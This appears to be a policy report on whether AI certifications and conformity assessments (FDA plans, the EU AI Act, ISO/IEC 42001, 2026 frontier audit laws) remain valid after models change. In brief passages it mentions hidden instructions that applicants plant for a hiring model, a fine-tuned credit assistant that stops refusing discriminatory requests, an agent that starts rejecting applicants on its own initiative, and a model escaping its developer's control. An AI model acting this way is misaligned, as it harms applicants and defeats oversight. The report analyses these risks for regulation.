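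A plan also assumes that the maker decides when its model changes. Many devices that generate text or images depend on a language model from another company. A discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026 raises the possibility that makers should monitor the underlying model as well as their own, but it sets no policy (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

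The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would make it easier to approve devices whose possible inputs are too varied to test. It would also weaken the protection a plan offers, since a fault could reach patients before the maker found it.

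A company that builds a generative X-ray tool on a supplier's model could keep a promise to test every new version before release only if its contract fixed the model's version or guaranteed enough notice to run the test.

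## The EU AI Act: when a changed system needs a new assessment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on AI whose strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one of these systems, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) needs a conformity assessment. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Companies can also plan changes in advance. In the United States, the FDA reviews such plans from device makers, but under the Act nobody outside the company has to approve the plan for most high-risk systems.

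In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems and set out what a provider must do for another company that changes the provider's system.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Annex III to the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. They fall in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, so the hiring tool is high-risk. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, for which EU safety law requires an outside assessment. Many medical devices are in this group. All high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

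| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education and other Annex III uses, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

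A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out outside assessments. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a company following them complies with the law. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or official substitutes exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. More biometric systems therefore need outside assessment when the standards are late.

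A vendor that assesses its own hiring tool is doing a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. The vendor has to examine far more than New York's bias auditors do, from its training data to how recruiters supervise the tool, but no independent person checks the result before the tool goes on sale. National authorities can investigate later.

Providers can also decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The rules on substantial modification then do not apply unless an authority overrules the provider. Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, June 2026) that this relies heavily on the provider's own documentation. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include companies that the Act regulates. The hiring tool cannot be exempted this way because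 it profiles people, and the Act always treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk.

### Later dates and an exemption for old designs

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because standards and guidance were late and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce them.

Systems already on the market are exempt, and the exemption can continue after these dates. If the vendor sells version 3 of the hiring tool to one employer in November 2027, it can still sell that version to other employers in 2030 without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The preamble to the original Act describes a significant change of design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The same test therefore determines when an assessed tool needs a new assessment and when an exempt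 tool needs its first one.

This gives the vendor a reason not to change version 3, even if retraining would make it fairer. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one has changed them.

### Choosing, paying and checking a notified body

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. The body also may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its independent judgement. These rules resemble the American ban on selling consulting to audit clients, but Article 31 has no cooling-off period and does not require assessors to rotate.

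The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so a lenient body may still attract more clients. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

Under another exception, new in 2026, providers pay an assessor they did not choose, as Gujarat's factories do. The exception covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf and is paid directly by the provider. The exception will probably cover few systems, because most Annex III uses need no outside assessor and the rule for companies'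 own models leaves out regulated products.

Each EU country has a notifying authority that designates and monitors notified bodies. If a body no longer meets the requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and under Article 37 the Commission can do this itself if the country fails to act. The authority also examines the certificates the body has issued and requires the body to suspend or withdraw any that should not have been granted. A certificate can therefore end through the auditor's fault, even if the system has not changed.

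Notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. This makes opinion shopping harder, because a provider cannot easily hide a refusal from the next body it applies to. A provider could still approach several bodies informally before applying to any.

The EU also needs enough of these bodies. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products, if regulators have checked the bodies' independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin to apply.

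### Certificates that expire and assessments that do not

A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for a regulated product and up to four for an Annex III system, according to *Article 44* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. The provider can ask for an extension, which requires a reassessment. A company that updates its system every month could release 48 versions while a four-year certificate is valid.

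If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The response must be proportionate, and the provider can appeal. The body also audits the provider's quality management system periodically, so it may notice a problem between assessments.

The hiring vendor assesses its own tool, so it gets no certificate and has no expiry date. Its assessment remains valid until somebody makes a substantial modification, whereas an employer in New York needs a new audit every year. The definition of a substantial modification therefore matters more for self-assessed systems than for those certified by an outside body.

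### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on the market or into service is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

Much depends on what "affects" means. Accuracy is one of the requirements, and almost any retraining changes a model's accuracy a little, so on a literal reading nearly all unplanned retraining would be substantial. The Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product law, offers a narrower test for products in general. CERRE summarizes it as a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. The guide also lets companies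 treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, but companies must still decide what counts as affecting it.

Under the Blue Guide, a company reassessing a changed system doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. If the hiring vendor added support for applications in Polish, it could reuse its test results for English ones, provided that English applicants still received the same scores. If it retrained the whole model, it could reuse far fewer of those results, because every score could change.

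CERRE suggests that the Commission sort changes by where they occur, since a change outside the model can matter as much as one inside it:

- The model can change through fine-tuning, new kinds of input or the removal of something it has learned.
- The surrounding system can change through new tools, data sources or standing instructions.
- The safeguards can change through new filters or safety thresholds.
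- The organisation can change who supervises the system or monitors it after release.

If an employer stops having recruiters read every application and instead rejects everyone below the cut-off automatically, this may affect compliance even though the software is unchanged, because human oversight is one of the requirements.

### Changes written into the first assessment

Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial modification already excludes foreseen changes, so the exception mainly adds the requirement to put them in writing.

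Suppose the hiring vendor writes that it will retrain the tool every year on the latest twelve months of applications, and that the impact ratio for women will stay at or above 0.85. A version with a ratio of 0.88 is within the plan, even if the previous version had 0.92. If the ratio drops to 0.82, the new version is outside the plan, and the vendor needs a new assessment before releasing it.

The vendor chose the 0.85 figure itself. It could have written 0.70 and avoided the new assessment, and no outsider would have questioned the lower figure before the tool went on sale. For a medical device, a notified body can object to a loose limit in the plan, much as the FDA can.

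CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A broad assessment costs more at first because the provider must show that the system would comply across the whole range of planned changes. A narrow one is cheaper but leaves more of the later work to whoever changes the system, possibly a customer.

### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, if the system remains high-risk. The same applies to a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. An employer that modifies or repurposes software it bought can therefore become responsible for the conformity assessment.

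The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 text, it must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. A provider that breaks these duties can now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. CERRE had asked for clarity on what the original provider must hand over, and the amendment provides some of it.

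A provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But Article 25 also requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide, and this duty has no opt-out. CERRE points out that a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses may therefore still have to cooperate.

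The company that makes the change seems to have no direct duty to tell the original provider. A vendor might not learn that an employer had rebuilt the vendor's hiring tool until the employer asked for the documentation or an applicant complained.

### The hiring tool: promotions, retraining and a new model

CERRE tests the definition on a hiring tool much like the one in this report. A retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The human resources department then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which are new to the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos and recommends who would fit the job.

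If the vendor did not foresee these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. Promotion is a separate high-risk use, the data are a new kind, and the video feature brings risks that nobody has assessed. The retailer would become the provider and would have to do the assessment itself, probably with less expertise than the vendor.

A new assessment might not be enough for the video feature. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the feature judged an applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions, it would probably be illegal no matter how carefully the retailer tested it.

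CERRE then considers variations on the case but does not resolve most of them. The answers below for the other four changes follow from the definition, but a court or regulator might disagree.

| Change | Who makes it | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Substantial |
| Ranking applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | Substantial if the first assessment covered only shop jobs |
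| Retraining on the past year's applications | Retailer | Not substantial if planned and within the stated limits |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Retailer | Not substantial if the vendor assessed those settings |
| A newer language model inside the tool | Vendor | Substantial if it was unplanned and accuracy changes significantly |

Extending the tool from shop workers to applicants for every job is hard to classify because its general purpose is still recruitment. CERRE finds it fairly clear that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial change, but sees no clear threshold for expansion within a single use. The vendor had assessed the tool against a profile for shop workers, which is little help in judging who would make a good accountant. This seems a strong reason to count the change as substantial.

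The retailer can adjust the cut-off in the vendor's settings screen without new code or data, but doing so can change who gets an interview and widen the gap between men and women. If the vendor tested cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the retailer chose 0.5, the retailer might become the provider. A vendor could prevent this by locking the settings to the range it had tested.

In CERRE's example, the vendor chooses to replace the language model, so the vendor remains responsible. The case is harder if the model's supplier changes the model without notice, which the repeated bias tests suggest can happen. The vendor could then be selling a substantially modified tool without knowing it. Its best protection is the written agreement that Article 25 requires between providers and their suppliers, if the supplier agrees to include a promise to notify the vendor of changes.

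Many software companies routinely compare a new version with the old one on real cases, though few job applicants would expect to be part of such a trial. Suppose the vendor sends 5% of real applications to a new version. A regulator could see this as development work or as the release of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can use a special procedure for real-world tests, which requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved.

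### The hospital where one update upsets the others

CERRE's second case is a hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and its suggestions are more cautious if A has rated the patient high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse, with a more sensitive threshold for those A has rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

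The vendor of system A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned this kind of update in its first assessment, so the change is probably not a substantial modification.

Suppose A used to give a group of elderly patients a 12% risk of serious complications, when the true figure was 8%, and it puts everyone above 10% in the high-risk group. After the update, A correctly gives them 8%, so they move to the low-risk group, which C monitors with a less sensitive threshold. C's vendor had tested that threshold on a low-risk group whose average risk was 3%. C may now raise the alarm too late for the elderly patients, and D may free their beds too early, even though A has become more accurate and nobody has changed C or D.

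No single vendor has clearly done anything that requires a new assessment. A's vendor kept to its plan, and the vendors of B, C and D made no changes. The hospital connected the systems, but it may not know how each one uses A's score. CERRE asks how the law should assign responsibility here but does not answer the question. The Act's rules on monitoring after release might help if C's vendor noticed more late alarms and traced them to A.

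A plan for system A could require its vendor to notify every hospital before a recalibration and to publish how many patients would change groups. The vendor of system C could then retest C's thresholds before the recalibration. This would work in a hospital with four systems and a record of how they connect, but it would be harder where software passes data between dozens of products.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly

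The definition of a substantial modification compares a changed system with the one first assessed. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, usually has no first assessment because its provider did not sell it for a high-risk use. It also has no single purpose that a change could depart from.

Article 25 clearly covers a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a chatbot and returning a ranked shortlist. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

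Most uses are less clear. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant. People in human resources start by using it to summarise CVs, then to compare two candidates, and eventually to suggest whom to interview, though nobody decided to deploy a hiring tool. CERRE describes a similar drift at a university, where teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark students' work by hand against those answers. If such help counts as a high-risk use, thousands of ordinary employers and schools could become providers without realising it. If it does not, staff could use a system for much of what a hiring tool does without anyone having assessed it for hiring.

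Article 25 is harder to apply to agents, which are systems that act on their own. If a company tells an agent to clear its human resources inbox, the agent might start sorting applications and sending rejections. Article 25 covers somebody who changes a system's purpose, but here the new purpose came from the agent's own behaviour.

The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification partly address this problem. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable would be taken to intend high-risk uses too, unless it consistently excludes them. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples showed the system ranking job applicants. This would shift some responsibility from employers who relied on the marketing to the companies that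 market assistants for every purpose.

### The computing threshold for modified models

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the trained models inside these systems. A company that modifies such a model can become the provider of the new model. The Commission published guidelines on when this happens in July 2025. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes them as non-binding but a good indication of how regulators will apply the Act.

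Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act regards as posing a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The company's duties as provider cover only its own modification.

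Before modifying a model, a company can calculate how much compute the change will use, so it can predict whether the rule will apply. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so very few companies will cross the threshold.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, though. The fine-tuning that made the credit assistant stop refusing discriminatory requests would have used a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so the assistant's maker would not become a model provider under the guidelines. The high-risk rules could still apply, because judging the creditworthiness of individuals is an Annex III use and the fine-tuning could be a substantial modification of the assistant. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore has to check both whether it has become a model provider and whether it has substantially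 modified the system built on the model.

Under the preamble to the Act, companies that modify a model only for internal processes are exempt from the duties of model providers if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are unaffected and the model poses no systemic risk. CERRE warns that these conditions may be hard to judge, since a back-office model can gradually become essential to a service that customers use.

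### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification, but the law sets no deadline for them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*. The Commission's list of planned guidance, reproduced on a Cypriot website as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes them. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

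The draft the Commission published in May deals only with which systems are high-risk. It was due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and the Commission consulted the public on it until 23 June.

Companies that need an answer sooner can look at guidance on related laws. EU medical device regulators have published a flowchart with examples of significant and minor software changes. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, and its definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that act, the question is whether an update opens new ways to attack the product, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

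For the hiring tool, this approach would distinguish a crash fix from a new feature that reads applicants' personal websites. The website feature lets applicants plant hidden instructions for the model, a risk the first assessment would not have covered. The approach is less helpful for bias, because a retrained model can treat a group worse without any new feature.

### A high or a low threshold

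CERRE argues for a high threshold, so that routine updates do not normally need a new assessment. Developers update AI systems constantly, and a company that fears a new round of paperwork may postpone improvements, including ones that make the system safer. Providers already have to monitor their systems after release.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and a high threshold for a new assessment would save companies like them work. CERRE says the paper expresses only its author's views, and that regulators, EU institutions and civil-society organisations joined the discussions of the drafts. The argument about postponed improvements is plausible, and device makers in the United States have the same incentive to delay them.

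The argument for a low threshold for substantial changes is that, for most Annex III systems, the company that made the change also judges whether it was substantial, and saves money by deciding that it was not. Even a sincere company may wrongly call a change minor, because retraining can harm a group that the developers were not thinking about. A low threshold would at least oblige the company to test the new version against all the requirements and record the results, which an authority could inspect later.

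A low threshold for reassessment burdens some companies much more than others. The hiring vendor assesses its own system and can reuse unaffected tests, so reassessing after a significant retraining may add little to the testing a careful company does anyway. A maker of medical devices may have to wait for a notified body. If each assessment took three months, a maker that updated monthly would fall further behind with every release. But reassessment also protects patients more than it protects job applicants, because an outside body checks the device maker's work.

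A low threshold would be hardest on customers. If changing a cut-off counted as a substantial modification, a shop with 40 employees could take on the legal duties of the system's provider. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for the original provider's changes than for adjustments customers make within settings the provider has tested. The Act's definition does not distinguish between the two.

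CERRE acknowledges that a high threshold could let a system change a great deal through small steps. The FDA wants each new version compared with the original because of the same danger. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra burden. Such a review would need a stored copy of the first version or its test results, and for the hiring tool it would help more if someone other than the vendor did it.

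## ISO certification: a certificate for the organisation, not the model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI systems and is not direct evidence of how well a particular model works. It can therefore remain valid after unplanned retraining that could invalidate an assessment under the EU AI Act. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. They do not certify organisations themselves, so a company that wants a certificate chooses and pays a certification body to audit it against the standard.

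### The requirements

A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring vendor would need an AI policy, an assessment of the tool's risks and an assessment of its effects on applicants. It would also have to plan changes, monitor results, audit itself and correct any faults it found.

None of these requirements sets a score that a model must reach. The standard leaves each organisation to set its own AI objectives and avoids specific guidance on management processes (ISO, 2023). Two vendors with very different limits on bias could therefore both be certified. An auditor could object if a vendor had ignored the risk of bias, but could not cite a figure in the standard that the vendor's tool had failed to meet.

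The certificate also does not prove that a company obeys the law. Auditors consider whether the management system can keep the company within its legal duties, but such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), an American accreditation body's summary of the rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, according to SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body. That alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certified vendor cannot assume that regulators will presume its tool complies.

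### The three-year cycle

The vendor first tells the certifier which parts of its business it wants certified, which outside suppliers affect them, and whether anyone has advised it on its management system. The certifier then plans the audits for a three-year cycle.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's documents and judge whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they visit, interview staff, watch the processes in operation and check records to find out whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. The vendor must correct major nonconformities before it gets the certificate, but it needs only a plan for correcting minor ones. If the certifier cannot verify the major corrections within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

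The certifier must then carry out a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. A full recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires. Each audit report lists significant changes to the management system since the last audit.

The vendor has to apply again if it wants to add a new activity to its certificate, such as a tool for choosing staff for promotion. The certifier decides what extra audit work this needs and may combine it with a surveillance visit. It can also make special visits to follow up complaints or major changes, and it can suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate.

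Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, and IAS requires the report to include a disclaimer about this. Suppose the vendor has released 12 versions of the hiring tool since the last visit and skipped its own bias test for two of them. An auditor who checks four releases at random has a 42% chance of missing both. Checking eight would reduce that to 9%.

### The statement of applicability

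Two vendors with the same certificate may have had very different parts of their business audited. Each company chooses the scope, and under the standard "organization" can mean just the part of a larger company that falls within that scope. A vendor could get certification for the team that builds its customer-service chatbot and leave out the team that builds its hiring tool. The auditors must decide whether the scope is appropriate, which limits the company's choice to some extent.

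Amazon's cloud division, for example, announced an ISO certificate in November 2024 that covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers of its other AI services could not rely on it at that time. Amazon also rents out models trained by other companies through Bedrock, and the certificate covers how Amazon runs the service, not how those companies trained their models. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025.

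Within the scope, the company also chooses its controls, the measures it uses to reduce risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, but not all of them are mandatory, as Mohandas notes in a blog post on the standard. The company must write a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It may leave out Annex A controls or add its own, but the statement must reflect every risk it has identified.

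Suppose the hiring vendor excludes the controls on third-party suppliers because it trains its own model. The exclusion is reasonable until the vendor adds a rented language model. A buyer can see this gap in the statement, but the certification mark on the vendor's website doesn't show which team the auditors visited or which controls they checked.

In *SECure*, a proposal for certifying the social and environmental impact of AI systems, Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley (2020) observe that, in certification generally, organisations share the mark widely while the statement is not publicly or easily available. They would include the statement in the certificate itself. Companies might object that a full list of security controls would help attackers, but a summary of the scope and the excluded controls would carry less risk.

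A certification mark on a company's website can also seem to apply to its product. ISO (2025) explains that a separate standard covers marking an AI product, process or service.

### Rules for the certifiers

*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that without a common framework, a company's result could depend heavily on who audited it. The standard itself therefore sets requirements for all bodies that certify management systems, including those for quality and environmental management. The cycle described above comes from this standard.

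ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, the auditors' technical knowledge and the contents of the certificate. It also has a mandatory annex on audit time, without which a certifier could win clients by offering a shorter, cheaper audit. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), published by BSI, Britain's standards body, gives the newness of this certification market as the reason for the specific rules on competence. Amazon and Anthropic got their first certificates before the standard was published.

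These standards make the audit process more uniform than the criteria vendors are judged against. Two certifiers should send competent people for a similar length of time and grade faults in a similar way, but each will judge the vendor largely against objectives and controls that the vendor chose. Financial auditors have both auditing standards and accounting rules, while ISO/IEC 42006 supplies only something like the auditing standards.

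The rules on independence are stricter than New York's for bias auditors:

- A certifier may not sell advice on management systems, and its auditors may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or how to fix it.
- People who advised a client should normally wait at least two years before they audit it.
- Whoever decides on the first certificate must be someone other than the auditors.
- A certifier that takes over a client from a competitor has to obtain evidence on past nonconformities, such as the earlier audit reports.

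The last rule makes it harder for a company to escape a strict certifier by switching, though one that has never had a certificate can still look for a lenient certifier. The certifier also agrees the audit dates with the client in advance and names the auditors early enough for the client to object. This notice makes an audit easier to organise but gives a careless vendor time to tidy its records.

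Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, traditionally by visiting their offices and watching their staff carry out a sample of audits. *Market Surveillance Visits to Certified Organizations* (2012), a paper from the accreditors' own association, the International Accreditation Forum, reports growing concern about whether this achieves the results that certification is supposed to deliver. An auditor who knows an accreditor is watching will probably be more careful than usual. The paper discusses visiting certified companies directly, which is closer to the back-checks in Gujarat, although someone checking a management system has no reading to repeat.

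### Certificates for one system

A buyer who wants evidence about the hiring tool itself needs a certificate for the tool, but that certificate may no longer apply after the tool changes.

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a certificate, which the testing and certification company TÜV Austria developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its catalogue has about 200 requirements on secure software development, model development, and ethics and data protection. For example, the finished model must meet minimum performance requirements on a representative test set that nobody used while building it. The developers first check themselves against the requirements. The auditors then review the documents, interview staff and inspect technical records. They issue a certificate for three years, with a monitoring audit every year or after major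 changes.

Under their rules, even a small change to the certified model requires a follow-up audit, though usually a shorter one than the original. The certificate therefore applies only to a model the auditors have examined, but a vendor that retrains every month would need 12 follow-up audits a year.

The catalogue also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only applications with a low potential for harm. The second of its four risk levels allows ethical violations only if they do not identifiably harm actual people. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects women harms identifiable people, so it would probably be too risky for the catalogue. Winter and colleagues also consider certification impossible if nobody can inspect the inside of the model, which would rule out a tool built on a rented language model. Cen and Alur are more optimistic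 about evidence from inputs and outputs alone.

Even this certificate depends on evidence about processes. Winter and colleagues cannot prove mathematically that a model is correct, so they check the data and methods that produced it. They often find it more constructive to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. They also assume that the data will not shift after deployment. That assumption would fail as soon as employers used the hiring tool for a different kind of job.

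Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, divide the certificate into three parts, covering the training data, the training process and the finished model. They tried this on a program that detects malicious software, and asked whether it could resist attackers who disguise their code:

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
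| Training data | Has anyone planted misleading examples? | Passed: the test found none |
| Training process | Did the developers use two techniques that make a model harder to fool? | Failed: they used neither |
| Finished model | Does it catch more than 95% of disguised malicious programs? | Failed: it caught none |

An auditor who tested only the model would have found that it failed. The other two results help explain the failure, because they show that the data were clean but the developers had skipped the protective techniques. A certifier could issue a separate certificate for each part or merge them under fixed rules.

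Anisetti and colleagues want certification to follow a model through its life cycle, but they do not work out a procedure. Their separate certificates for data, process and model suggest one. If the hiring vendor retrained its tool on new applications with the same method, the data and model certificates would lapse, while the process certificate might still hold. The vendor would not have to start over, but an auditor would have to test the new model before anyone could rely on it. Their demonstration covers one program and one property, and a pass mark for fairness would be harder to agree on than one for catching malicious code.

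Because AI systems evolve fast, Gupta and colleagues would instead make certificates valid for only a very short time, though they do not specify how long. They would automate as much of the recertification as possible so that small companies could afford it. Automated checks can repeat a measurement cheaply, but they are less suited to judging whether the measurement still makes sense when the system is put to a new use.

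In a similar scheme from 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the company AIUC offer a SOC 2 examination, which covers a supplier's controls, combined with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that includes technical tests. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assessments, reports in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that the tests take place every quarter, and she mentions no separate rule for retraining. If no other tests are required, a vendor that retrained its agent the day after a test could run the new version for about three months before anyone outside the company tested it.

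### What each certificate is worth after retraining

| Scheme | Main object | Regular checks | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Yearly | Stays valid if the company follows its processes |
| Winter and colleagues | One trained model | Yearly | Needs a follow-up audit |
| Anisetti and colleagues | Data, process and model separately | Not specified | Must follow the change |
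| Gupta and colleagues | One system's social and environmental impact | Frequent recertification | Lasts until its early expiry |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Quarterly tests | Next quarterly test at the latest |

If the hiring vendor released a new version every month, one three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could span 36 versions. Like a SOC 2 Type 2 report, it would be evidence about the vendor's procedures, not about whether version 36 shortlists qualified women as often as qualified men. Winter and colleagues' certificate comes much closer to showing this, but only for the version the auditors examined.

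A process certificate is still useful to an employer that will receive all 36 versions. If nobody at the vendor checks new releases, a good test result for version 1 gives little reason to trust version 2. The employer could ask for both the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with its statement of applicability, and the vendor's latest test results, with the version number.

### Whether certified firms do better

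ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for good evidence on whether certified companies build better AI, but there is some evidence on the effects of older management-system standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster, but the evidence on workplace injuries was much weaker. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that American facilities that joined ISO 14001, the environmental standard, spent less time in breach of environmental regulations.

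Both studies tried to account for the possibility that better-run firms are more likely to seek certificates, but neither assigned certificates at random, so the results may still partly reflect that difference. They also measured outcomes that outsiders could observe, such as survival and breaches of the law. To study ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, researchers would need comparable results for certified and uncertified vendors, and few vendors publish any. New York's bias audits share a formula and could be a starting point if each one identified the vendor and the version of the tool.

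## Audits of frontier developers: the 2026 laws, pledges and proposals

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders may examine their work. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

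In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers, California passed two laws about the auditors themselves, and Virginia ordered a study. At the White House, six companies also signed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors. Like an ISO certificate, most of these schemes concern the company's safety procedures more than the behaviour of any one model.

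### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July, puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the number of operations, so a developer can't exempt a model from the law by retraining it.

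The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An auditor could therefore find that a developer fully complies with the act even if the hiring vendor rents its model and the model unfairly rejects women who apply for jobs.

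From 1 January 2028, Illinois law requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from using models internally. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York, which impose transparency and reporting duties.

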